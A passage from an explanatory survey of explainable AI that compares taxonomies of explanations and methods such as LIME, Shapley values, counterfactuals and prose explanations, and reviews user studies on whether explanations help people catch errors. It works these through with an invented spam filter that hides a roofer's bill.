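where size is the number of rules and λ is the price of each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This could create a systematic fault. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 messages are first bills from new tradespeople, and a filter needs one extra rule to handle them correctly. The rule would cut the error rate by only half a point, so the algorithm would leave it out and the filter would hide all five. Somebody who read the filter's rules might notice the gap, and could lower λ or add the rule by hand.

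Rudin's evidence is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age, debt and number of arrests, and much of it comes from Rudin's own projects. It doesn't show that interpretable models are always as accurate as others. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the pneumonia project of the 1990s. For images, Rudin describes a network that identifies a bird by comparing its head, throat and feathers with parts of training photographs. Rudin says such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. The comparisons determine the network's answer, so they aren't post-hoc explanations. But the network also learns its measure of similarity, and a user may not be able to tell why it treats two patches of feathers as alike. For general-purpose AI assistants, nobody has an interpretable substitute of similar ability.

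### Secret models and models too large to read

Some models are black boxes only because they are proprietary. Rudin notes that COMPAS would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, since experts designed it by hand. But a company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers learned that three rules would predict equally well. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Rudin accepts that too broad a ban could discourage companies from taking part in useful work.

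Another defence of secrecy is that it stops people from gaming the model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model should reward only real improvements, so that people who raise their credit scores also become more creditworthy. This may be possible for some credit models, but it is a poor answer for a mail filter. A criminal who learns that "payment" adds two points can write "amount owed" instead and send the same fraudulent message.

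Publishing a model doesn't help much if it is too large to read. A list of if-then rules is a simple kind of model, but few people could follow one with thousands of entries. Rudin cites a psychological estimate that people can handle about seven things at once, and warns that some methods produce 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. The ISO/IEC draft says that millions of parameters are not usually intelligible. It also defines *simulatability*, people's ability to work out a model's output in their heads from its criteria, which is a much stricter test than being able to look at the rules.

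Sometimes people can read each decision but not the whole model. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions in a row can have 1,024 endings, but each decision depends on only ten answers. A loan applicant could check those ten and find a wrong input. To find a systematic fault, somebody might have to examine hundreds of other paths, or test the tree on many cases and count its mistakes.

Leblanc argues that interpretable models need explanations too, because some facts about a model aren't visible in its structure. Very different sets of data can produce the same straight-line model, so someone who sees only the line can't tell whether it fits the data well. Other tools can show which training examples had the most influence, or what change to an application would reverse the decision. Leblanc writes that interpretability gives "clarity, not a guarantee". In some experiments, people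 were worse at catching a model's mistakes when they could see how it worked.

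## What can an explanation explain?

Showing people how a model works is only one way to explain what it did. A user who finds the roofer's bill in the junk folder might ask which words counted against it, how the filter treats bills in general, or when it began hiding them. Each question has a different *object of explanation*, the thing the explanation is about, which some researchers call the *explanandum*. A true and clear explanation of one object can leave a fault in another hidden. For example, a description of the filter's general rule won't reveal that the address book failed to load.

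The table sorts explanations by what they explain. The row on internal parts uses an imagined neural network as its example. The other rows use the invented mail filter, which hides any message that scores above 3.

| Object | Question | Explanation for the hidden invoice | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Why did the filter hide this message? | "Payment" added 2 points and an unknown sender added 1.5 | A wrong input or a bad reason | How many other messages the same reason affects |
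| The model as a whole | How does the filter decide? | It hides any message from a stranger that mentions payment | A systematic fault | A wrong input to this decision |
| An internal part | What does this part of the network detect? | One unit responds strongly to requests for money | Reliance on a cue that nobody intended | Whether this decision was wrong |
| The training data | What did the filter learn from? | Fake invoices, but no real bills from new tradespeople | Wrong labels or missing cases | What rule the filter learned from the data |
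| The input record | What did the filter have to go on? | The subject "Payment due" and a sender not in the address book | A wrong input | A bad rule |
| Uncertainty | How close was the decision? | The score was 3.5 and the limit is 3 | A doubtful single decision | A confident mistake |
| A change after learning | What did the filter learn, from what, and when did it change? | It would have delivered this bill until the user marked a ninth fake invoice as junk in May | A systematic fault that came from learning | A fault that was there from the start |
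| The goal or procedure | What did the developers train the filter to achieve? | As few mistakes as possible, with a lost bill counting the same as an unwanted advert | A wrong goal | A failure to achieve the goal |
| Evidence in the world | Is the bill genuine? | It gives the right address and the date of the roof repair | A single wrong decision | Why the filter was wrong, and whether it will be wrong again |

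Evidence in the world settles whether the bill is genuine, though it is not about the filter. Explanations of the filter can at most give the user a reason to look for that evidence.

A system can apply a bad rule to accurate inputs, so checking the inputs may not reveal the fault. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that screened applicants to a London medical school in the 1970s and 1980s. Its data did not list ethnicity, but it inferred ethnicity from surnames and places of birth, and lowered the chances of applicants from ethnic minorities. An applicant could have checked their record and found every entry correct, while an explanation of the decision might have shown that they were denied an interview because of their surname.

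A system's uncertainty is a poor guide to its systematic faults. If the roofer's bill had also contained a link that added 3 points, it would have scored 6.5, far above the limit, even though it was genuine.

### One decision or the whole model

A *local explanation* covers one decision, and a *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Guidotti and colleagues define both using a simpler model that imitates the black box. Let b be the black box and D a set of records with their correct answers. To explain the whole model, a procedure f has to produce a readable model c that imitates b in general:

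f(b, D) = c

People then read the explanation from c. To explain one decision, c only has to be readable for the record in question, x. A second procedure, ε, then produces the explanation e:

e = ε(b, c, x)

The correct answer for x doesn't appear in this formula, so the user still has to judge whether the decision was right.

For a filter as simple as the invented one, a user can work out the local explanation from the global rule and the input record. This doesn't work for a large network. A summary of the network that is usually right may be wrong about this bill, and a correct explanation of this bill may not apply to the next one.

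Systematic faults often call for an explanation of a group of cases, rather than of one case or the whole system. In the taxonomy by Nunes and Jannach, an explanation can cover a single option, a group of options or the system's output as a whole. Guidotti and colleagues also recommend looking at exceptions, cases that fit the rule in an explanation but have a different outcome. They say people hardly ever do this, although it can be more informative than the explanation itself. For the mail filter, the exceptions would be strangers' messages about payment that turned out to be genuine. A user who saw ten of them, all from tradespeople, would have found the fault.

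### Three published schemes

Guidotti and colleagues divide research on black boxes into four problems:

- *Model explanation* gives a global account of a black box.
- *Outcome explanation* gives a local account of one decision.
- *Inspection* shows some aspect of how the model behaves, such as a graph of how its predictions change as one input varies.
- *Transparent design* avoids the black box by training a readable model from the start.

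*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) keeps these categories but separates transparent design from the other three, which start from an existing black box.

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) concentrates on neural networks. One example is the image classifier ResNet, which has about 50 million learned numbers and performs about 10 billion operations to classify a picture. An explanation of *processing* reduces those operations to an understandable account of why an input led to an output. An explanation of *representation* describes what information the network contains, such as what a layer or a single unit responds to. The difference is like that between following a program as it runs and describing how it stores its data. The third category is *explanation-producing* systems, which developers design to be easier to explain.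 Some of these write a sentence beginning with "because" with each answer.

Explanations of representation can expose a cue that the network shouldn't be using. Gilpin and colleagues describe a test of one such method, which measures how strongly a named concept shows up inside a network. Researchers train several versions of a network on pictures with the object's name written across them, and vary how often the name is right. They find out separately which versions rely on the writing. The method passes if it detects the concept of writing strongly in those versions and weakly in the others. However, somebody has to think of the concept first. The most successful explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' study of dog-breed classifiers had the same limitation.

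The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has a scheme for organisations that use AI to make decisions about people. It appears in ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance that is under review because of a data law passed in June 2025. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision.
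- **Responsibility:** who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what data the organisation used in the decision and to train the model.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- **Impact:** how it considered and monitored the system's effects on individuals and society.

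Each type of explanation can be about a particular decision (*outcome-based*) or about how the organisation designed and ran the system (*process-based*).

The schemes overlap as follows.

| Object | Guidotti and colleagues | Gilpin and colleagues | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decision | Outcome explanation | Processing | Rationale |
| The model as a whole | Model explanation or inspection | Processing | Rationale, in part |
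| An internal part | Inspection, in part | Representation | No category |
| The training data or input record | No category | No category | Data |
| The goal | No category | No category | Fairness, in part |

All three schemes cover explanations both of single decisions and of something more lasting, but they draw the line differently. Guidotti and colleagues separate LIME's explanation of a single prediction from a decision tree that imitates an entire network, while Gilpin and colleagues put both under "processing". The ICO instead uses "process" to mean the conduct of the organisation.

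Two of the categories, transparent design and explanation-producing systems, are ways of building a model, not things to be explained, and either could explain one decision or many. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reports a classification that avoids mixing the two. It separates an explanation's scope (one result or the entire model) from the method that produces it, the user's question and the way the system presents the answer.

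ICO's scheme is the only one of the three with a category for data, which is probably the most useful category for a person who suspects a mistake. An explanation of the data lets people challenge a decision that used incorrect or irrelevant data or left out something that mattered. But ICO says the main aim of an explanation is to justify the result to the person affected, and an organisation can justify its conduct without revealing an error. A bank could truthfully describe its careful checks for bias and still have the wrong salary in an applicant's record.

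None of the three schemes has a category for evidence in the world or for a change after learning.

### Traces of the system's reasoning

Developers have most often used *inference traces*, which explain the steps that a system took. Nunes and Jannach conclude that most of the explanations in the studies they reviewed were of this kind. Examples include the chains of rules from early expert systems, which developers often turned into sentences. But Nunes and Jannach say these traces often did not help end users.

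For the roofer's bill, a trace would list the points for each feature and compare the total with the limit. A developer could use this to check whether the filter had followed its rule. But the user wants to know whether the bill is real and whether the filter has hidden any others, and the trace doesn't show either.

In 37 of the reviewed studies, users could ask why the system requested a particular piece of information, in 13 why it hadn't given a different answer, and in 10 what it would have advised if the inputs had been different. Other systems explained the options, for example by listing the advantages and disadvantages of a recommended product. Users can compare these with their own needs.

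The review contains little direct evidence about finding errors. None of the user studies it covers focused on whether explanations helped people tell a system it was wrong or identify its defects. Nunes and Jannach searched for papers in August 2016, before today's AI assistants existed.

### What did the system learn, and when did it change?

The black box b in the formulas above is one fixed model. A filter that learns in use is a series of models, and an explanation of the model in June doesn't show what has changed since May.

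Suppose the weights for "payment" and an unknown sender both started at zero. Each time the user marked a fake invoice as junk, the filter added 0.2 to the first and 0.15 to the second. After n corrections, the roofer's bill would score

0.2n + 0.15n = 0.35n

After eight corrections, the bill would score 2.8 and reach the inbox. The ninth correction would raise its score to 3.15, so the filter would hide it. After the tenth, it would score 3.5, as it did in June.

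An explanation of June's decision would list the same two weights whether the developers had set them or the filter had learned them from the user. An explanation of the change would add that the weights came from ten fake invoices and that the ninth correction changed the decision. The user could then search the junk folder for other bills that had arrived since that correction. Such an explanation could also have shown the people in the study by Cramer and colleagues who used the junk button to delete legitimate mail that their clicks were training the filter.

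This kind of explanation is harder to give for a neural network, where one round of training can change millions of numbers slightly. A list of those changes would be useless to most people. Developers could instead run the old and new models on the same 1,000 messages and show the user which messages the models treat differently. If the new model hides 12 more messages and 10 of them are tradespeople's bills, the user will probably see the problem. The developers must have kept the old model to do this, and somebody still has to judge whether each change is an improvement.

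People may need this information most when a system's new behaviour surprises them. Sadeghi and colleagues classify such surprises using examples from smart homes. One kind is *disobedience*, such as when a dishwasher won't start at 7 pm because its owner, Bob, once set a rule to save electricity at peak times. Another is *context-aware behaviour*, in which the system acts on information the user may not have. At midnight during Bob's party, for example, the house dims the lights, turns down the music and locks the front door because it has learned a "bedtime mode" from his routine over the previous couple of weeks.

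In the dishwasher case, Bob needs to be reminded of a goal he set himself. In the party case, "It is midnight" would explain the decision but not why the system's behaviour had changed. "The system learned this bedtime from your last two weeks" would explain the change, and Bob would then understand that the system had wrongly treated a habit as a rule. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that people need explanations more when a behaviour is complex, costly or rare. A newly learned behaviour is always rare at first. But their taxonomy comes from research papers and imagined scenarios, so it doesn't show how often each need arises.

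To explain a change, a system must have kept a record of it. In Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel's research seminar report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), Verena Klös proposes what to record. Klös's systems follow rules that each state a condition, an action, and the effect expected within a certain time. A heating system might have the rule "If the room is below 19 degrees, turn up the radiator, and expect 20 degrees within half an hour." For each action, the system logs the trigger, the circumstances, the rule, and the expected and actual effects.

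If turning up the radiator doesn't have the expected effect, perhaps because a window is open, the system can learn a more specific rule. Klös distinguishes the question "Why was learning necessary?" from "Why was adaptation necessary?", which concerns a single action. To answer the question about learning, the system stores the original rule, the new one and the evidence for the change. The gap between the expected and actual effects is also a sign of a possible fault, even if no user notices anything. In 2019, experts could read these records, but Klös had not yet turned them into explanations for other people.

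### An assistant that explains its procedures

Systems that carry out tasks raise a similar problem. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes ICEE, which produced explanations for an office assistant called CALO. People had written some of CALO's procedures, and CALO had learned others partly or completely.

In one example, CALO has to buy a laptop. It must get three quotes, have somebody sign an approval form, and send the order to the purchasing department. If the user asks why it is working on a particular step, ICEE can draw on three kinds of reason:

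- **Relevance:** the step serves a goal that the user already accepts.
- **Applicability:** the conditions for starting the step held when it began.
- **Termination:** the step isn't finished, because a condition for ending it doesn't yet hold.

For instance, CALO might still be collecting quotes because it needs them to buy the laptop, it had a specification to start from, and it has only two quotes so far.

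None of these reasons justifies the procedure itself. Suppose an employee who always skipped the approval form had taught CALO how to buy equipment. CALO would send the order as soon as it had three quotes, and it could correctly explain every step by citing the procedure it had learned. To find the fault, the user would need to know that the approval form was missing, or that the procedure came from that employee.

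ICEE can retrieve CALO's past actions, its possible next steps, and a procedure's *provenance*, which includes who wrote the procedure or how CALO learned it. When McGuinness and colleagues wrote their paper, they were still extending ICEE to handle procedures that CALO learned from instruction and demonstration. The paper shows how a system could store this history, but not whether the history would help people find more faults.

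They also interviewed ten people who had used CALO for about two weeks. Many didn't know whether to trust a result because they couldn't tell what sources it came from. These users said they could trust CALO's results with little or no further checking if it named its sources. This would save time when the sources were good and CALO had used them correctly, but users who stopped checking would miss errors when the sources were bad or CALO had misused them.

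### Systems that explain themselves

ICEE gives an explanation only when the user asks a question. Bob would probably ask when the lights went out, but the owner of the hidden invoice doesn't know there is anything to ask about.

*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) defines self-explainability as a system's ability to determine what needs explaining and explain it to a particular audience. In the MAB-EX design, the system monitors its behaviour and surroundings, analyses what influenced its decisions, builds an explanation from a model of causes and effects, and presents it to the user. Much research on explainable AI tries to show what happens inside a model, whereas a self-explaining system describes the behaviour of a whole device or service, sometimes without examining the internal workings of its components.

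A mail service with this ability might tell the user, "Since Tuesday, the filter has hidden three bills from new senders." But it would first have to identify the bills as worth reporting. If it reported only the messages that the filter had scored as borderline, it would miss any bill that the filter had classed as junk with high confidence.

A separate program might do better than the filter. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) point out in *In Terms of Explainability* that one system can explain another, as when a smart-home app explains the behaviour of a coffee machine. A calendar app that knew about the roof repair could notice that the roofer's bill was in the junk folder, which the filter could not do from its own data.

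Leue and colleagues first define an explanation as information that contributes to somebody's understanding of an explanandum (the thing being explained), in a given context and for a given goal. After working through the requirements for building explainable systems, they propose adding that a good explanation must be correct. Correctness matters when a system decides on its own what to tell people, because a false message about three hidden bills could send the user looking for a fault that isn't there.

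Beyer and colleagues reviewed 105 studies and found that most approaches to self-explainability were still concepts, few had been implemented in practice, and there was no standard way to evaluate them.

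## What forms can an explanation take?

An app that found the roofer's bill in the junk folder would still have to explain why the filter had put it there. It could list the features that counted against the bill, highlight the word "payment", show similar messages or give the reason in a sentence. These are different *forms of explanation*, and the user has to do something different with each.

To compare them, suppose the filter now gives every message a spam score from 0 to 1 and hides those above 0.7. A message from a known sender that doesn't mention payment scores 0.1. Mentioning payment alone raises the score to 0.5, an unknown sender alone raises it to 0.3, and both together raise it to 0.9. The two features reinforce each other, because together they add 0.8, which is more than the sum of the 0.4 and 0.2 they add separately. The roofer's bill has both, so the filter hides it.

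| Form | Explanation of the hidden bill | What the user must do to find an error |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | "Payment" 0.5, unknown sender 0.3 | Check that each feature is correct and deserves its weight |
| Highlighting | The word "payment" in yellow | Judge the marked words, and think about what the marks leave out |
| Rule | Hide a message if it mentions payment and the sender is unknown | Check that both conditions hold, and think of exceptions |
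| Similar cases | Two fake invoices from the spring | Decide whether the bill resembles them in ways that matter |
| Counterfactual | With a known sender, the bill would have reached the inbox | Check the fact in question, and ask whether it should matter |
| Prose | "This looks like invoice fraud by a stranger" | Separate claims that can be checked from ones that only sound right |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "The sender is new. New senders who want money are often criminals. So this is probably fraud." | Check each step, and whether the conclusion follows |

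*Form* here is separate from how the explanation appears on screen. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) sorts presentations into numerical, visual, textual and interactive types, and notes that the same feature weights can appear as a bar chart, a table or a verbal summary. Researchers have tested some forms far more than others. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found feature weights in 58 user studies, similar cases in 14, rules in 10 and counterfactuals in 8.

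### Feature weights from LIME

If a filter just adds up points, the points explain the score. When features interact, or there are thousands of them, a separate procedure has to reduce the model's behaviour to a few weights. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one case:

1. Make altered copies of the message by removing features at random.
2. Run each copy through the filter and record its score.
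3. Give more importance to copies that are closer to the original.
4. Find the weighted sum of a few features that best reproduces the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

Here f is the black box, G is a family of simple models, and the explanation is the model g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which for text rules out any g that uses more than a set number of words. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

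L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z, where πₓ(z) measures how close z is to the original and z′ records which features z still has.

With two features, there are four versions of the roofer's bill. Suppose LIME uses each version once and gives the original an importance of 1, the versions with one feature removed ½, and the version with neither feature ¼. The best fit then gives "payment" a weight of 0.53 and an unknown sender 0.33. If LIME gives distant versions almost no importance, the weights approach 0.6 and 0.4. Both results are correct for their settings, so a user who sees different weights from two tools hasn't necessarily found a fault in either.

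Even approximate weights can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57.3% of the time.

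Since a LIME explanation covers one case, users may need to look at several to find a fault like this. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that picks a small, varied set of cases whose explanations together cover the features that matter most often. In their experiment, people who saw these cases were better at picking the sounder of two models than people who saw random cases.

### Shapley values

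In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) adapted a different method from game theory, where *Shapley values* divide a team's winnings among its players. Their SHAP tool treats features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. It adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

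For the roofer's bill, there are two orders:

| Order | "Payment" adds | Unknown sender adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Payment" first | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Unknown sender first | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | **0.5** | **0.3** |

The starting score of 0.1 plus the two Shapley values gives the bill's score of 0.9. In general, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [|S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

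F is the set of all features, S is any set of features that doesn't include i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always ½.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only weights of this additive kind with three properties. First, the weights and the starting score add up to the model's output. Second, a missing feature gets a weight of zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its weight doesn't fall. LIME's usual settings don't guarantee all three. In the fit with weights of 0.53 and 0.33, for example, the simple model gives the bill a score of 0.88 instead of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's procedure produces Shapley values when it uses one specific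 measure of closeness.

These properties make the division of credit consistent but not easy to interpret. Without the word "payment", the bill would have scored 0.3, but a user might take the 0.5 to mean that it would have scored 0.4. The two Shapley values also don't show that the features reinforce each other, which is the main fault in how this filter treats tradespeople.

Exact calculation is often impossible. With 46 features, as in the pneumonia data, there are about 70 trillion combinations, so programs sample them or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model. Most models also can't run with an input missing. SHAP fills the gap with an average over the values the missing feature could take, and often assumes for simplicity that the features are independent.

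Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022), in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, point out that a feature's Shapley value shrinks when a closely correlated feature is added to the model. They give the example of a protected characteristic that drops down the ranking because the model also includes several of its consequences. Similarly, if the filter also recorded whether a message was the first from its domain, that feature could lower the Shapley value of "unknown sender". An explanation that listed only the top few features might then leave out both, even though a broken address book had caused the mistake.

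### Highlighting

Highlighting marks the weights on the input itself, so users can see the important words or image regions in context. A program can find these weights by removing or masking each part of the input and measuring how much the output changes, or by calculating how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each part.

Highlights don't easily show how parts of an input relate. In an example from Sun, a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a piece of evidence. Highlighting single words might pick out "Rodney", "California" and "USA" without showing how the model used them. A newer kind of highlight links phrases, such as "the most populous county in the USA" in one text and "Los Angeles County" in the other. A user can check that link and would notice if the model had matched the phrase to the wrong county.

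Highlights also can't mark a reason that isn't in the text. No word in the bill shows that the roofer is missing from the address book, so a user who saw only "payment" highlighted would miss half the reason.

### Rules and similar cases

A rule states conditions that are enough to produce a decision. If the model is a list of rules, the system can show the one that applied. Otherwise, a program can fit a short list of rules or a decision tree to the black box's outputs. The imagined filter hides a message only when both features are present, so the rule in the table is exact. It reveals the interaction that the Shapley values do not show, but not how close a message came to the limit.

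A program can explain a decision with similar cases, which it finds by measuring the distance between the new case and every case in the training data and choosing the nearest ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which describes several forms of explanation built for the same loan decisions, notes that examples usually give little direct insight into how a model works. They can still expose an error. If one of the "fake invoices" is a real bill that the user deleted with the junk button, the user has found a wrong label in the training data.

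The user also has to judge whether the cases are really alike. The filter might rate the roofer's bill as similar to a fake invoice because both mention payment and come from strangers, but the user can see that the roofer's bill refers to a real roof.

### Counterfactuals

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan with £45,000. A company can give this explanation without revealing how its model works, and applicants can understand it without knowing anything about models.

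A program looks for the smallest change that produces the desired result. Wachter and colleagues express this as

argmin over x′, max over λ, of λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original case, x′ is the altered one, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between the two cases. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then increases λ until the model's output is close enough to y′. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

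d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

This divides the change in each feature k by that feature's typical spread in the data (its median absolute deviation, or MAD), then adds up the results. A one-point change in an average grade then counts for more than a one-point change in an exam with a wide range of scores. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, and these explanations are easier to read.

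The roofer's bill has two equally small counterfactuals. Without "payment" it would have scored 0.3, and with a known sender it would have scored 0.5. Both scores are below the limit of 0.7, so removing either feature would have sent the bill to the inbox. "Payment" has the higher Shapley value, which suggests that it mattered more, but the decision depended on both features. If the limit were 0.4, the Shapley values would be the same, but a known sender would no longer have been enough to send the bill to the inbox.

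If the address book has failed to load, only the counterfactual about the sender will lead the user to the fault, so a program that shows only the other one won't help the user find it. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals in many situations. They see guiding people in checking their records as one important use. For example, a loan applicant who really earns £45,000 learns both that the lender has the wrong figure and that the decision depended on it.

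Counterfactuals can also reveal systematic faults. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce models biased against black students. They asked what would have given each of five students an average prediction. For both black students, the answer was a higher exam score and being white, while for the three white students it was only a different exam score. A white student who saw that explanation would have had no reason to suspect that the model used race.

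The counterfactual that a formula rates as the smallest change may not be the one people prefer. In a pilot with 20 crowd workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred counterfactual was the closest one in only 64% of cases. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that users and designers may disagree about how much effort a change would take.

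A range may be more helpful than a single value. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw counterfactuals with exact values, while others saw ranges, feature weights or no explanation. Only the people who saw ranges made significantly better estimates than those without explanations, although the three kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from each other. People who saw ranges were also more willing to let the AI set the price, but only when they could see all ten facts about the house. Relying on the AI was often sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own, but it doesn't show that they could spot its bad estimates.

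### Prose and step-by-step reasoning

A program can write a prose explanation by filling in a template, such as "Hidden because the message mentions ___." Increasingly, a language model writes it instead. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used SHAP to find the three features that contributed most to each prediction. It then gave those features and the prediction to a language model, with instructions to add to the SHAP reasons rather than replace them.

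The user has to watch for details the language model adds. Given "payment" and "unknown sender", it might write that the bill "uses the pressure tactics typical of invoice fraud". The filter has no feature for pressure tactics, even though the explanation sounds reasonable.

Language models can also explain their own answers. Sun distinguishes systems that answer and then explain, systems that explain and then answer, and systems that learn to do both together. An explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. In *chain-of-thought reasoning*, a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. These steps can affect the answer, but they may not include everything that affected it.

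An explanation written as steps gives the user more to check than a single sentence does. If one step is "The user has had no building work done", a user who has had work done knows it is false and can stop checking the steps there. But Sun notes that reasoning can contain wrong steps even when it makes a model's answers more accurate, so a wrong step is a reason to check the answer but doesn't prove the answer wrong.

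Prose can also be too persuasive. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students examined chest X-rays with an AI's help, and explanations in words led to more overreliance than saliency maps did. A map shows where to look, while a sentence can name a disease, so the difference may be due to content as well as form.

### Does form matter when the content is the same?

In *What do we even know about interpretability?*, Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman separated form from content by showing people the same model as a set of logical rules and as a table of points to add up. The rules were alternatives joined by "or", each made up of conditions joined by "and".

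A set of rules and a points system can describe the same mail filter. Suppose one rule hides messages from unknown senders that mention payment, and another hides messages from unknown senders that contain a link. The points system gives a message 2 points for an unknown sender, 1 for mentioning payment and 1 for containing a link, and hides it if the total is at least 3. Both hide the same messages, but the rules make it obvious that the filter never hides mail from a known sender, while a user reading the points has to work this out.

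Skirzynski and colleagues found that people relied on the model more when they saw the points, and made more costly errors. When the researchers replaced the whole numbers with awkward decimals, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the mail example, this would be like changing the points to 2.07, 1.13 and 0.98, which hides the same messages. Perhaps people question neat points less because they look easy to understand. *On Interpretability and Overreliance* (Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun, 2024) reports a related experiment that allowed for what people already believed. It found that readable models could cause overreliance, and that the amount varied between models that seemed equally readable.

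The form of an explanation affects how long people spend looking at it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether students would drop out of university. Participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's suggestion and decided again. The second decision took about 1.9 times as long when highlighting showed the feature weights as it did with no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text.

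Taking longer didn't necessarily mean reading carefully. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants who received it didn't follow it. This figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations that matter. The AI agreed with every participant's first choice on that case, so participants had little reason to read on, and the researchers later judged that they had hidden the instruction too well.

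Changing an explanation's form does not always have a clear effect. In *From the Task Boundaries of Narrative Text to Structural Anchoring, Uncertainty Triggers* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 240 people read explanations of cause-and-effect diagrams. Half read direct prose, and half read a story with the same facts. Those who read the story had somewhat better odds of answering questions correctly, but the main analysis was also compatible with a large effect in either direction. In a separate study, 24 people could use the diagram and both texts. They tended to start with the diagram and numbers, and turned to the prose when they were unsure about something, such as the direction of an effect.

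### Evidence that people hear or read

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) measured error detection directly. They assigned 75 people to each of seven conditions. Each person accepted or rejected a system's answers to 40 questions that people had asked Google. Half the answers were wrong, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one.

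The evidence came from the Wikipedia passage where the system had found its answer. Participants got the whole passage, the sentence that contained the answer, or a sentence-length summary written by a person. Everyone who got evidence also got the system's confidence, as a percentage that the researchers had adjusted to match how often the system was right.

| What came with the answer | Accuracy when heard | Accuracy when read |
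|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% | Not tested |
| Confidence | 68.1% | Not tested |
| Confidence and a summary | 71.3% | Not tested |
| Confidence and one sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Confidence and the whole passage | 70.4% | 77.6% |

A single sentence worked best for listeners. The whole passage took 30 to 40 seconds to hear, and listeners who got it did not do significantly better than those who heard only the system's confidence. Readers did best with the passage, although its advantage over the sentence was small enough to be due to chance. Listeners can't easily skip ahead or go back as readers can. Nearly 65% of listeners found the passage too long, while over 85% of readers thought it was the right length.

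Length wasn't the only problem for listeners. The summary took as long to hear as the single sentence but contained more information, and it wasn't significantly better than confidence alone.

People who heard only the system's confidence accepted 40% of the wrong answers. That share fell to 34% with a spoken sentence, 32% with a written sentence and 30% with a written passage. Because half the answers were right, the figures imply that people accepted about 76% of right answers with confidence alone and 85% with a spoken sentence. So the spoken sentence helped people recognise right answers slightly more than catch wrong ones.

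The experiment is good evidence that the best length for an explanation depends on whether people listen or read. It is weaker evidence about how much written explanations help, because nobody read an answer without evidence. González and colleagues also left out questions where the system was correct but its evidence didn't support the answer. In ordinary use, such cases would lead people to reject some correct answers.

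### Why can a plausible explanation be unfaithful or useless?

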